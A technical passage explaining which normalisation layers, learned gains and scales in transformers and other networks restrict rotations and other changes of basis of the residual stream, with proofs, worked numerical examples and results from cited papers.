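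*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) uses this procedure to convert LayerNorm transformers into RMSNorm transformers. The paper describes it as a change in the order of operations that does not change the output. After the conversion, each normalisation consists only of Norm(x).

### What the division permits

The division cannot be folded into a matrix, because doubling x leaves Norm(x) unchanged, whereas a linear map would double its output. The division treats every coordinate alike, but it still limits the choice of basis.

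Orthogonal matrices pass through it because they preserve length, so Norm(Qx) = Q Norm(x). Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, prove that, apart from an overall rescaling, nothing else passes. Suppose that Norm(Ax) = B Norm(x) for every non-zero x. Written out, this is

Ax/RMS(Ax) = Bx/RMS(x),

and multiplying by A⁻¹ and rearranging gives

A⁻¹Bx = (RMS(x)/RMS(Ax)) x.

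The right-hand side is a multiple of x, so the matrix A⁻¹B maps every vector to a multiple of itself. It must multiply all vectors by the same number μ, because if it multiplied u and v by different numbers, it would change the direction of u + v. Hence RMS(Ax) = RMS(x)/μ for every x, so A changes all lengths by the same factor and is therefore an orthogonal matrix times a constant. Allowing B to add a constant vector makes no difference, since Norm(−x) = −Norm(x) forces that vector to be zero. Real implementations add a small ε inside the square root to avoid dividing by zero, and Murphy and Brostow note that this rules out even the overall rescaling.

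Let A = diag(2, 1), which stretches the first coordinate by a factor of 2, and suppose some matrix B satisfies Norm(Ax) = B Norm(x) for every x. A doubles the length of (1, 0) and leaves (0, 1) unchanged. Norm removes the change in length, so B must be the identity. But Norm(A(1, 1)) = Norm(2, 1) ≈ (1.26, 0.63), while Norm(1, 1) = (1, 1), so no such B exists.

A full-rank change of basis therefore does not always leave a transformer's function intact. It would if the readers took the stream without normalising it, as the next weights do in the word-embedding example from *Toy Models of Superposition*. *KroQuant* (Bouquet, Khodamoradi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on compression, also makes the broader claim. It lists several methods that transform a network's activations, including one that learns a general invertible matrix, and states that language models can absorb all of them through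 RMSNorm. But its appendix notes that RMSNorm does not commute with a non-orthogonal matrix, which contradicts that statement and agrees with the proof above.

An invertible d × d matrix has d² degrees of freedom and an orthogonal one has d(d − 1)/2, so the division removes slightly more than half of them. The remaining freedom includes every rotation that mixes coordinates.

Murphy and Brostow rely on the fact that the permitted changes of basis preserve angles. For each word, they compute the direction in the stream that most increases a model's tendency to produce it, then compare the angles between these directions across models. If stretching the stream were allowed, the angles would be arbitrary. They also fit a rotation from one language model's directions to another's on 6,000 words. On words left out of the fit, the rotated directions recover about 92% of the steering effect that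 the best linear map achieves. They acknowledge that the division doesn't explain this agreement, because it constrains each model separately.

### The computational invariance theorem

Once the gains, biases and means are removed from the normalisation layers, a single rotation can be applied throughout a transformer without changing its output. Ashkboos and colleagues state this as a theorem in *SliceGPT* and call the property computational invariance. They use row vectors and put the normalisation after each addition. *QuaRot* (2024), a follow-up by Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, puts it before each layer, as most current models do. The version below uses that order and column vectors.

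Let E be the embedding matrix, with one column per token, and U the unembedding. The stream starts as a column of E. Each attention or feed-forward layer then replaces x with

x + W_out φ(W_in Norm(x) + b_in) + b_out,

and the model's final scores are U Norm(x) + b_U. W_in stacks all of the layer's readers, and φ stands for everything between them and the writer, whether attention or an activation function. The theorem allows any orthogonal Q. Making the following replacements everywhere in the model leaves its output the same for every input.

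| Part of the model | Original | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | E | QE |
| Readers | W_in | W_in Qᵀ |
| Reader biases | b_in | b_in |
| Writers | W_out | QW_out |
| Writer biases | b_out | Qb_out |
| Unembedding | U | UQᵀ |
| Unembedding bias | b_U | b_U |

The proof follows one input through both models and shows that the new stream is always Q times the old one.

1. At the start, the old stream is a column of E and the new stream is the same column of QE, so the claim holds.
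2. Suppose that it holds when the stream reaches some layer, so that the new model has Qx where the old one has x. The normalisation gives Norm(Qx) = Q Norm(x).
3. The readers compute W_in QᵀQ Norm(x) + b_in. Since QᵀQ is the identity, this is W_in Norm(x) + b_in, exactly as in the old model.
4. φ receives the same numbers as before and returns the same vector z.
5. The writer produces QW_out z + Qb_out, which is Q times the old output.
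6. The skip connection adds Qx, and the sum is Q times the old sum. The claim therefore holds at the next layer too.
7. At the end, the unembedding computes UQᵀQ Norm(x) + b_U, which is the old vector of scores.

In step 4, φ needs no symmetry of its own, because the readers cancel Q before the nonlinearity and the writer restores it afterwards (Thrash, Chen and Kolouri, 2026, *Output-Aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*).

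Ashkboos and colleagues used this freedom to shrink models. They rotate the stream onto its principal components, the directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them, and delete those with the least variation. The rotation leaves the model's output unchanged, but the deletion is an approximation. Removing 25% of the directions raised Llama-2 70B's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 3.32 to 4.60. They had planned to compare this with deleting the original columns or rows with the smallest norms, but that worked much worse, raising perplexity into the thousands after only a few columns.

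They also found that the principal directions differ from block to block. To use a separate Qℓ for each block, they inserted the matrix Qℓ₊₁Qℓᵀ into the skip connection, which adds a multiplication to the modified model.

### Why the gains must go first

The theorem assumes that the gains are already folded into the readers' weights. In the following example, which has two coordinates and one output, the gain is still separate. The input is x = (3, 4), the gain is γ = (2, 0.5) and the reader is W = (1, 1), with no mean subtraction or bias. RMS(x) = √12.5 = 3.536, so Norm(x) = (0.849, 1.131). Multiplying by the gain gives (1.697, 0.566), and the reader adds these entries to give 2.263.

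Folding gives W′ = W diag(γ) = (2, 0.5), and the output is

2 × 0.849 + 0.5 × 1.131 = 2.263.

Now rotate the stream by 90 degrees with the matrix R that has the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). The new stream is Rx = (−4, 3), which the division turns into (−1.131, 0.849). The folded reader becomes W′Rᵀ = (−0.5, 2), and the output is

(−0.5) × (−1.131) + 2 × 0.849 = 2.263.

Suppose instead that the gain stays where it is and only the reader changes, to WRᵀ = (−1, 1). The gain multiplies (−1.131, 0.849) by (2, 0.5) and gives (−2.263, 0.424). The reader returns 2.263 + 0.424 = 2.687. This is wrong because the rotation has moved the old second coordinate into the first position, where the gain doubles it instead of halving it.

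In *QuaRot*, Ashkboos and colleagues therefore absorb the gains before they rotate. In column notation, their rule for the key matrix is W_K → W_K diag(γ)Qᵀ. They apply the rotation to Llama-2 models to spread unusually large activations over many coordinates, which makes the activations easier to store in four bits.

Yukhimchuk and colleagues solve the same problem by changing the architecture. A user multiplies the embeddings by a secret orthogonal matrix before sending them to an untrusted server, which runs a correspondingly rotated model. They replace each vector of gains with a single number and then fine-tune GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B to adapt, which leaves perplexity 0.4% higher. For a trained pre-norm model, folding the gains into the readers also makes the rotation exact and leaves the function unchanged, so the replacement isn't needed.

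### Biases in the rest of the block

A bias is easier to rotate than an unfolded gain, because rotating a bias b gives Qb, which is still a list of d numbers. Biases therefore break the symmetry, as *Toward Manifest Relationality* says they do, only if they stay fixed while everything else is rotated.

A bias follows the basis of the vector it is added to. The output biases of attention and feed-forward layers are added to the stream, so they rotate with it, as in the theorem. A rotation may spread a large entry in coordinate 7 of such a bias over all the coordinates, but the function stays the same, so it can't be used to prefer one description to the other. Reader biases do not rotate with the stream, because a reader's output is a vector inside the layer with its own basis. Yukhimchuk and colleagues use this to give each attention head two further rotations, one shared by its queries and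 keys and another for its values. The query, key and value biases rotate with their vectors.

The value bias can disappear altogether. Let pₛ be the weight that a head gives to token s and vₛ that token's value before the bias. The head's output is

Σₛ pₛ(vₛ + b_V) = Σₛ pₛvₛ + b_V,

because the attention weights sum to one. The head adds the same b_V however it distributes its attention. Stacking the value biases of all the heads into one vector b_V, an analyst can set them to zero and replace the attention output bias b_O with b_O + W_O b_V, where W_O is the attention layer's writer. This fails in variants of attention whose weights do not sum to one.

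A key bias also drops out if the position of a token does not affect how its key enters the score. The score between a query q and the key kₛ is then

qᵀ(kₛ + b_K) = qᵀkₛ + qᵀb_K.

The last term is the same for every s. Attention weights come from a softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides them by their sum, so adding the same number to every score does not change the weights, and the analyst can delete b_K. A query bias does not cancel, because the term it adds to the score, b_Qᵀkₛ, differs from token to token. It raises the scores of keys that point along b_Q, whatever the current query is.

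The same rules apply to LayerNorm's β before attention. Folding adds W_Vβ to the value bias, which can then be folded into the output bias. It also adds W_Kβ to the key bias, where it cancels in the softmax, so only W_Qβ, in the query bias, remains inside the head.

Llama models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of coordinates in each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position. For a query at position t and a key at position s, the key bias adds qᵀRₛ₋ₜb_K to the attention score, where Rₛ₋ₜ is a rotation that depends on the distance between them. This term varies with s, so the bias no longer cancels and can make a head attend more to tokens at certain distances. Rotary embeddings also restrict the basis of the queries and keys. Yukhimchuk and colleagues restore exactness by allowing only rotations within the same coordinate pairs. This restriction doesn't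 apply to the residual stream, because the weights that read from it cancel its rotation before the rotary embeddings are applied.

A bias added before a ReLU cannot be moved after it, because the bias sets the neuron's threshold. In ReLU(wᵀx + b), the neuron switches on when wᵀx exceeds −b. However, only the ReLU ties the hidden layer to its axes, since any change of basis can be applied to the bias vector as well. For example, reordering or rescaling the neurons applies the same matrix to the bias vector, so each threshold stays with its neuron.

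### BatchNorm at inference and in training

BatchNorm, common in convolutional image networks, normalises each coordinate, or channel, separately. It subtracts a mean mᵢ and divides by a standard deviation sᵢ, both measured across many examples, and then applies a gain and a bias:

BN(x)ᵢ = γᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ)/sᵢ + βᵢ.

Once training is over, mᵢ and sᵢ are stored constants. BatchNorm is then only a rescaling and a shift of each channel, and both fold backwards into a convolution that comes just before it. With rᵢ = γᵢ/sᵢ, the convolution's new weights and bias are

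W′ = diag(r)W and b′ = r ⊙ (b − m) + β.

Murphy and Brostow apply this to R(2+1)D-18, a convolutional network that recognises actions in video. They conclude that its BatchNorm layers don't restrict the choice of basis at inference. The ReLU after each residual addition limits changes of basis to permutations and positive scalings of the channels.

In training, mᵢ and sᵢ come from the current batch, so there is no fixed matrix to fold. Within one batch, BatchNorm is still a rescaling and a shift, so some matrix B can compensate for a rotation of its input. But the B required can differ between batches. For example, a batch in which the first of two uncorrelated channels varies twice as much as the second needs a different B from a batch in which they vary equally. A fixed B can compensate for permutations and non-zero scalings of the channels, but not for rotations in general. BatchNorm therefore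 singles out the channel basis throughout training, even though it can be folded into the weights of the finished network.

### A numerical check of six normalisations

Bouquet and colleagues tested which normalisations commute with a rotation. They drew 32 random vectors with 64 coordinates and one random orthogonal matrix. They rotated the vectors, normalised them, rotated them back and compared the results with those from normalising the original vectors. The first two columns of the table give their results, and the third follows from the folding rules above.

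| Normalisation | Largest error in any entry | After folding what folds |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | 0.0000017 | Every rotation passes |
| LayerNorm | 0.92 | Every rotation passes |
| BatchNorm | 1.3 | No restriction at inference; rotations still fail in training |
| GroupNorm | 2.1 | Only rotations that keep the groups separate pass |
| AdaLN | 4.2 | Rotations still fail |
| AdaRMSNorm | 4.4 | Rotations still fail |

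The RMSNorm error is rounding error, so that version of RMSNorm must have had either no separate gains or equal ones. Unequal gains would fail, as they did in the worked example.

Bouquet and colleagues attribute the other failures to mean subtraction, to learned scales and shifts for each channel, or to both. That explanation fits LayerNorm as it stands, but both operations can be folded into the neighbouring weights. Thrash and colleagues explain more exactly that subtracting the mean singles out the all-ones direction. For example, the vector (3, −3) has mean zero, but the 90-degree rotation R sends it to (3, 3), which LayerNorm's mean subtraction reduces to (0, 0). If the analyst first folds the mean subtraction into the writers, LayerNorm no longer subtracts the mean after the rotation. The division turns (3, 3) into (1, 1), and the rotated reader recovers what it would have received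 without the rotation. If the analyst also folds the gains and biases into the readers, LayerNorm becomes the RMSNorm in the first row.

Even when mean subtraction is not folded into the weights, it does not single out individual coordinates, because the all-ones direction it removes has the same entry in every coordinate. Murphy and Brostow show that the division and mean subtraction together commute with every rotation that keeps this direction fixed. In three dimensions, these are the rotations about the line through (1, 1, 1), and most of them mix all three coordinates.

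GroupNorm splits the coordinates into groups and normalises each group by its own mean and standard deviation. The mean subtraction, gains and biases can be folded into the neighbouring weights, but the division by each group's standard deviation remains. A rotation within a group commutes with this division, while one that mixes two groups generally does not. GroupNorm therefore singles out blocks of coordinates, but no particular axes within a block.

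Of these failures, those of AdaLN and AdaRMSNorm matter most for Bouquet and colleagues, who compress diffusion transformers. These models generate an image by removing noise in many steps. AdaLN recomputes its scales and shifts from information such as the current step, so its scales are gates rather than gains. Folding them would require a different reader matrix for every set of values, so Bouquet and colleagues apply their transform while the model runs, to 32 coordinates at a time.

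## LayerScale, ReZero and other learned scales beside a linear map

The gains inside a pre-norm block come just before a layer's input linear maps. LayerScale and ReZero put learned scales after the layer's output linear map, so the scaled vector goes straight into the residual stream. The output map can absorb the scale, but no later map can.

### Why deep networks acquired branch scales

Bachlechner, Majumder and colleagues (2020), in *ReZero is All You Need*, replaced x + F(x) with x + αF(x), where α is one learned number that starts at zero. Every layer then begins training as the identity. Their toy model shows why this helps. If each of L layers has a single neuron with weight w, the network computes

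x_L = (1 + αw)ᴸ x₀.

With α = w = 1 and 64 layers, the output is 2⁶⁴ times the input, and any small change in the input grows by the same factor. With α = 0, the output equals the input at every depth.

The ReZero transformers dropped LayerNorm and used one learned scale, α, for both sublayers of a block. On a benchmark of Wikipedia text, a 12-layer model reached a set quality in 8,800 training steps, against 13,690 for the original transformer design. Starting α at one took 14,506 steps, so the speedup came from starting it at zero. With 64 layers, the model trained normally when α started at zero but diverged when it started at one. The learned scales stayed small, averaging about 0.09 in magnitude with 12 layers and 0.02 with 64.

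Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2021) introduced LayerScale in *Going deeper with Image Transformers*. It gives each coordinate of F(x) its own learned scale, x + diag(λ)F(x). Their image classifiers had become hard to train beyond 18 blocks. They started every λᵢ in a network at the same small value, which depended on depth: 0.1 for up to 18 blocks, 10⁻⁵ for 24 and 10⁻⁶ for deeper networks. The original ReZero did not converge in their setting, so they restored LayerNorm and learning-rate warmup before comparing it with LayerScale. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent.

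| Scale on each branch | 12 blocks | 18 | 24 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9 | 80.7 | 81.0 | 81.9 |
| One number, from zero (adapted ReZero) | 78.3 | 80.1 | 80.8 | 81.6 |
| One number, from a small value | 80.4 | 81.6 | 81.1 | 81.6 |
| One per coordinate, from zero | 79.7 | 81.5 | 82.1 | 82.7 |
| One per coordinate, from a small value (LayerScale) | 80.5 | 81.7 | 82.4 | 82.9 |

Separate scales for each coordinate made little difference in shallow networks and were worth 1.3 points at 36 blocks.

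These results date from 2020 and 2021, but vision models still use LayerScale. The public training recipe for DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns from unlabelled images, includes it with a starting value of 10⁻⁵, according to *Growing to See* (2026). The evidence is less favourable for language models. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) added LayerScale to a Llama-style model with 1.2 billion parameters, and average accuracy on 12 benchmarks fell from 48.3% to 47.4%. This was a single run, but the drop is more than four times the standard deviation between baseline runs with different random seeds.

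### Folding a branch scale into the writer

Suppose that F ends in a writer with matrix W and bias b, whose input is z. Then

diag(λ)(Wz + b) = (diag(λ)W)z + λ ⊙ b.

Folding λ into the writer multiplies row i of W by λᵢ, which gives the matrix diag(λ)W and the bias λ ⊙ b. Folding a normalisation gain into a reader multiplies column i by γᵢ instead. Zero entries do not prevent either fold. Touvron and colleagues conclude that LayerScale adds nothing to the functions the architecture can express.

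As with gains, the fold must come before any rotation of the stream. Suppose the writer outputs (1, 2) and λ = (0.1, 0.5), so the layer adds (0.1, 1) to the stream. After a 90-degree rotation R, with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), the layer should add (−1, 0.1). If the analyst rotates W but leaves λ in place, the writer outputs (−2, 1) and the layer adds (−0.2, 0.5). If the analyst first folds λ into W, giving W′ = diag(λ)W, the rotated writer RW′ outputs the correct (−1, 0.1).

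ReZero's α is a scalar, so it commutes with every matrix (αQ = Qα), and the analyst can rotate the weights that write to the residual stream without first folding α into them. The original ReZero transformers have no LayerNorm, so the layers that read the stream take it directly, and any invertible matrix, not only a rotation, can serve as a change of basis.

Folding λ into the weights of F requires F to end in a linear map, with nothing between that map and the scale. If a ReLU follows the last matrix, only non-negative scales can pass back through it, and a normalisation there blocks the fold. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, add the condition that no other part of the network may use the same matrix. If two layers share a matrix but have different scales, each layer needs its own copy.

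### Scales on hidden units

Scales also occur inside layers. (IA)³ adapts a pretrained model to a new task by training only three vectors per block, which multiply the keys, the values and the hidden activations of the feed-forward layer. According to *Scaling Down to Scale Up*, a survey of such methods, these vectors amount to about 0.02% of the parameters of T0-3B, a three-billion-parameter language model. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) introduced (IA)³. The vectors start with every entry at one, so the model is unchanged at first. Of the compact methods the paper compared on T0-3B, only (IA)³ was more accurate than training all the weights.

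The feed-forward vector ℓ comes after the activation function σ and before the writer. In a layer without a gate,

W_down(ℓ ⊙ σ(W_up x)) = (W_down diag(ℓ)) σ(W_up x).

This holds for every σ and every ℓ, including negative and zero entries. The feed-forward vector can be merged into the weights, just as the key and value vectors can, because it is applied immediately before the next matrix. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023) mistakenly states that the feed-forward vector leaves a small overhead, although the survey's own code applies it at that point. One practical reason to keep the vectors separate is that a server can then process examples from several tasks in one batch, each with its own vectors, whereas a folded matrix fits only one task.

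Folding ℓ backwards into W_up is harder because the scale has to cross σ. For a single unit with scale ℓ, some number m must satisfy

ℓσ(z) = σ(mz) for every z.

For ReLU, ℓ·ReLU(z) = ReLU(mz) holds with m = ℓ if ℓ is zero or positive, provided that the unit's bias is multiplied by ℓ too. A negative ℓ fails because the left side is then never positive and the right side is never negative. GELU and SiLU, which is z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), both behave like z/2 + cz² near zero, with c positive. If φ is either function, matching the z terms in ℓφ(z) = φ(mz) gives m = ℓ, and matching the z² terms gives ℓ = m² = ℓ². So only ℓ = 0 and ℓ = 1 work, as Li and colleagues also find.

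For example, doubling GELU's output at z = 1 gives 1.68, while doubling its input gives 1.95. At z = −1, the results are −0.32 and −0.05. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) attributes the difference to an intrinsic scale that smooth versions of ReLU introduce. GELU's bend has a definite width, unlike ReLU's kink, which looks the same at every magnification.

In a gated feed-forward layer, the hidden vector is σ(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x). A learned scale ℓ on this vector can be folded into the rows of W_up, whatever its values, because W_up x does not pass through an activation function.

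The learned scales on the keys and values come directly after linear maps, so they fold into the rows of W_K and W_V. A key scale could also move to the queries, because an attention score is a sum of products of query and key entries. Li and colleagues show that with rotary position embeddings, moving the scale to the queries generally requires it to be the same on both coordinates of each rotated pair. *NormFormer* (Shleifer, Weston and Ott, 2021) uses a coarser scale, one learned number for each attention head's output, which folds into that head's columns of the attention writer.

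In a feed-forward layer, the activation function gives an analyst a reason to study single hidden units, but none of these scales does.

### A scale on the skip path

A scale can also multiply the stream itself. Shleifer and colleagues tried

xₙ₊₁ = Sₙxₙ + Fₙ(xₙ),

where Sₙ is a diagonal matrix of learned numbers that start at one. In models with 125 million parameters this lowered perplexity from 20.34 to 20.11, with 355 million it made almost no difference, and with 1.3 billion it did not help. In vision models, *MetaFormer Baselines for Vision* (2022) compared it with LayerScale and with scales on both paths, and the skip scale did best.

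No writer or reader can absorb Sₙ, because no matrix lies on the skip path. Without normalisation, however, an analyst can remove it by measuring the stream in different units at each depth. Let Pₙ be the product of all the skip scales before layer n, so that P₀ is the identity and Pₙ₊₁ = SₙPₙ. If no scale is zero, Pₙ has an inverse, and the new coordinates are yₙ = Pₙ⁻¹xₙ. Substituting xₙ = Pₙyₙ gives

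yₙ₊₁ = Pₙ₊₁⁻¹(SₙPₙyₙ + Fₙ(Pₙyₙ)) = yₙ + Pₙ₊₁⁻¹Fₙ(Pₙyₙ).

The skip path now copies its input unchanged. Each reader W of layer n becomes WPₙ, each writer W becomes Pₙ₊₁⁻¹W, and the writer's bias is also multiplied by Pₙ₊₁⁻¹. For example, let x₀ = (1, 1), let S₀ = diag(2, 0.5) and let the layer add (4, 1). The original stream becomes (6, 1.5). In the new coordinates the layer adds (4/2, 1/0.5) = (2, 2), and the stream becomes (3, 3), which is (6, 1.5) divided by the skip scales. A skip scale of zero cannot be removed in this way, because it erases a coordinate and no invertible change of coordinates can undo that.

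After this rewriting, the unnormalised network is an ordinary residual network. All its layers must share one change of basis, as Godfrey and colleagues showed for residual connections, but it can be any invertible matrix. The skip scales therefore don't single out coordinates.

RMSNorm changes this conclusion. The readers now receive

Norm(Pₙyₙ) = Pₙyₙ/RMS(Pₙyₙ).

The Pₙ in the numerator folds into the readers as before. The divisor is

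RMS(Pₙyₙ) = √((p₁²y₁² + … + p_d²y_d²)/d),

where pᵢ is entry i on the diagonal of Pₙ and yᵢ is coordinate i of yₙ. This is a weighted length, and no linear map can absorb the weights. If Pₙ = diag(2, 1), the divisor is 1.41 for y = (1, 0) and 0.71 for y = (0, 1), although the two vectors have the same length.

The weights restrict which changes of basis remain possible. The first normalisation comes before any skip scale and divides by the ordinary length, so a shared change of basis must be an orthogonal matrix Q, up to an overall factor. Q must also preserve the weighted length at each later normalisation, which means QᵀPₙ²Q = Pₙ². Q can therefore mix two coordinates only if their weights pᵢ² are equal at every normalisation. If all the weights differ from one another at even one depth, only sign flips and the overall factor remain.

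A skip scale in a normalised network breaks the stream's rotational symmetry, unlike LayerScale, even though both are diagonal matrices of learned numbers. An analyst could still rotate the stream by replacing the skip scale Sₙ with the full matrix QSₙQᵀ, but the network would stretch the rotated axes by the same amounts as before, so those directions would remain identifiable. The matrices that SliceGPT inserts into the skip path don't single out directions in this way because they are orthogonal and so preserve length.

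If every entry of Sₙ is the same positive number, that number cancels between the numerator and divisor of RMSNorm, so the scale can be removed completely, apart from the effect of the small ε. With LayerNorm and unequal scales, the subtracted mean becomes weighted, as well as the divisor. The mean subtraction can then no longer be folded into the writers alone, because multiplying a zero-mean stream by Sₙ generally gives it a nonzero mean.

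### Why a foldable scale can still matter in training

Two networks that can express the same functions may learn different ones. For example, ReZero and a zero-initialized writer matrix both make a layer start by adding nothing to the stream. ReZero's effective writer matrix is αW, with α = 0 and W random at the start. The alternative has no scale and sets the writer matrix itself to zero, as *Mean Mode Screaming* (2026) does in most of its training runs for diffusion transformers with up to 1,000 layers. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the effective matrix. By the chain rule, the gradient for W is αG, which is zero at the start, and the gradient for α is the sum of all the products WᵢⱼGᵢⱼ. ReZero's first step can therefore only move the effective matrix along the random W, while the writer without a scale can move in the direction of G immediately.

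Touvron and colleagues tested whether LayerScale's benefit comes from the scales' final values or from learning them. They trained a network, kept its final scales, and retrained the other weights from scratch with those scales fixed. With 12 blocks, accuracy was 80.6%, about the same as with learned scales, but with 36 blocks it was 81.6%, compared with 82.9% for learned scales. The deep networks apparently benefit from the scales changing during training.

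Weight decay is another reason to learn a separate scale. In *Learnable Multipliers*, Velikanov, Chahed and colleagues (2026) argue that gradient noise makes weight matrices grow while weight decay shrinks them. The two effects balance at a size roughly proportional to the square root of the ratio of learning rate to weight decay, regardless of what size would suit the data. A separate scale without weight decay can correct this. They tested the idea on the unembedding by changing the balance point while keeping the effective learning rate constant. When the gain before the unembedding was fixed at one, the loss became clearly worse at extreme settings. The loss stayed stable with either a learned gain for each coordinate or a single learned gain, so correcting the overall size did not require a scale for each coordinate.

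Velikanov and colleagues then attached such scales to matrices throughout a language model. They report that this improved benchmark scores about as much as replacing Adam with the newer optimiser Muon did. All the scales fold into the weights after training. The drop that Zhao and colleagues measured with LayerScale must also come from training, because a plain Llama-style model can express everything their scaled model can.

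Extra scales also make the learned parameters harder to interpret. Doubling λᵢ and halving row i of the writer, along with the matching bias entry, leaves the function unchanged, so a large λᵢ doesn't by itself show that a layer writes strongly to coordinate i. The analyst has to look at row i of the folded matrix. Velikanov and colleagues found that redundant scales can drift along such symmetries until low-precision arithmetic becomes unstable, and that a little weight decay on the scales prevents this.

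## Gains that a normalisation keeps from being folded

A pre-norm gain can be folded into the matrix that reads from the residual stream, which comes directly after it, and LayerScale can be folded into the matrix that writes to the stream, which comes directly before it. If a normalisation stands between a gain and the matrix, folding changes the number the normalisation divides by. Current designs have such gains in three places: before a normalisation that reads the residual stream, after a normalisation whose output is added to the stream, and on normalised queries and keys.

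### A gain before the division

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, add a second learned vector λ to RMSNorm, in front of the division, and call it PreAffine. The ordinary gain γ stays in place after the division, so a reader W receives

γ ⊙ λ ⊙ x / RMS(λ ⊙ x).

The vectors γ and λ in the numerator both fold into the reader, which becomes W diag(γ ⊙ λ). The divisor is RMS(λ ⊙ x), a weighted length like the one that skip scales produce, and no matrix can absorb its λ. For λ = (2, 1), the divisor is again 1.41 for x = (1, 0) and 0.71 for x = (0, 1). With γ = (1, 1) and the reader W = (1, 1), the output is 1.41 for both vectors. Folding λ into the reader and dropping it from the divisor gives W′ = (2, 1), and the output becomes 2.83 for (1, 0) but stays 1.41 for (0, 1).

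Bouquet and colleagues write that a separate scale for each channel of a normalisation's input can fold into the normalisation's learned scale and shift. This is true of BatchNorm, which normalises each channel separately, but not of RMSNorm, as the example shows, or of LayerNorm, because their divisors combine all the coordinates.

With skip scales, the weights in the divisor are products of all the earlier scales. PreAffine sets these weights independently at each normalisation, and symmetry depends on how they differ from one normalisation to the next. If every normalisation in a network had the same λ, with no zeros, an analyst could fold λ into the embedding and all the writers, so that the stream became y = λ ⊙ x. Each normalisation would then divide by the ordinary length of y, and every rotation of y would leave the function intact.

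When normalisations have different λs, no single rescaling of the stream removes them all. The analyst can still mix coordinates i and j if the ratio of |λᵢ| to |λⱼ| is the same at every normalisation. For example, λ = (2, 1) at one normalisation and (4, 2) at another allow every rotation of the two coordinates once the analyst has rescaled the stream, but (2, 1) and (1, 1) allow none that mix them. If the ratio varies between normalisations for every pair of coordinates, the analyst can only permute the coordinates and multiply each by a non-zero number, adjusting the λs to match. These transformations form nearly the same group as for ReLU.

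Trained models make heavy use of this freedom to weight coordinates unequally. Qiu and colleagues trained two-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens, with and without PreAffine. Both versions had gated attention, which multiplies the attention output by numbers computed from the input. PreAffine lowered the largest activation from 2,800 to 640 and the final loss from 1.957 to 1.954. In a mixture-of-experts model with 24.6 billion parameters, it lowered the largest activation from 1,960 to 988. Coordinate 304 had large values for nearly every token in the version without PreAffine, and no single coordinate did in the version with it.

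Without PreAffine, most ordinary gains stayed close to 1, but the gain at coordinate 304 fell as low as 0.004. With PreAffine, the large numbers moved into λ, which reached 7.19 at coordinate 1326, where γ was only 0.06. Folding multiplies the two to give 0.43, so this column of the reader would look only moderately small. But λ enters the divisor squared, so a given value at coordinate 1326 adds about 52 times as much to the squared length as the same value at a coordinate where λ is 1. The coordinate therefore has a large influence on the size of all the others, which fits Qiu and colleagues' account of why such coordinates exist. This influence can't be seen from the folded reader alone.

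PreAffine moves the large values out of the stream but does not remove them from the computation, because they reappear in λ ⊙ x. Early in training they also appear in the stream, and Qiu and colleagues suggest that this is because λ has not yet grown enough. When they rounded their larger model's weights and activations to four bits, it lost an average of 2.8 points of accuracy across benchmarks with PreAffine, compared with 1.5 points without it.

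### A gain between a normalised output and the stream

Some models normalise a layer's output before adding it to the stream:

x + γ ⊙ Norm(Wz),

where W is the writer and z its input. According to *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), Gemma 2, Gemma 4, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1 all do this, with a separate gain for each coordinate, after both the attention writer and the feed-forward writer. Gemma 2 also normalises each layer's input, while Olmo 3, like OLMo 2, normalises only the outputs.

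This gain occupies the same place as LayerScale, but it can't be folded into the writer. Let Wz = (3, 4) and γ = (2, 0.5). Normalising first and then applying the gain gives (1.70, 0.57). If the analyst replaces W with diag(γ)W and deletes the gain, the normalisation receives (6, 2) and returns (1.34, 0.45). This result has the right direction, but the correct vector is 1.26 times as long. For Wz = (4, 3) the factor is 1.63, so no constant can correct the error. The gain can't be folded forwards into a reader either, because the reader would then also rescale everything else in the stream.

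The division is not what blocks a rotation here. Since Norm(QWz) = Q Norm(Wz), the writer could absorb any rotation Q if the layer had no gain, or the same gain at every coordinate. With unequal gains, the rotated stream needs the layer to add

Q(γ ⊙ Norm(Wz)) = Q diag(γ) Norm(Wz),

and Q diag(γ) is generally a dense matrix, which an entry-by-entry gain cannot reproduce.

One might hope to get around this by changing the gain as well. The analyst can rotate the writer's output by any orthogonal R and choose a new gain γ′, and this works if

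diag(γ′)R = Q diag(γ).

Multiplying each side by its own transpose eliminates R and leaves

diag(γ′)² = Q diag(γ)²Qᵀ.

The left side is diagonal, so the right side must be too. For γ = (2, 0.5) and a 45-degree rotation, the right side has the rows (2.125, 1.875) and (1.875, 2.125), so no γ′ exists. In general, Q may reorder coordinates, flip their signs, and mix coordinates whose gains have the same absolute value. The same Q applies to the whole stream, so it can mix coordinates i and j only if |γᵢ| = |γⱼ| in every layer that has an output gain.

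This restriction also applies to models that normalise only the outputs of their layers. The layers in these models read the residual stream without normalising it, so their weights could absorb any invertible matrix applied to the stream. But a final normalisation before the unembedding still rules out everything except rotations and an overall scale factor, and the gains on the layer outputs rule out most of the rotations.

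Li and colleagues attribute the privileged basis of LayerNorm gains to the diagonal form in which models store them. Folding a pre-norm gain into the weights removes that form, and the privileged basis with it. An output gain cannot be folded, so it remains diagonal.

### What sharing a stream adds

Whether the diagonal form is a real limitation or just one way of writing a more general layer depends on how many layers have output gains.

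Suppose that a designer replaced γ with an unrestricted matrix G, so that a layer added G Norm(Wz). Let its singular value decomposition be G = QΣUᵀ, where Σ is the diagonal factor. The orthogonal Uᵀ passes through the division, which gives

G Norm(Wz) = QΣ Norm(UᵀWz).

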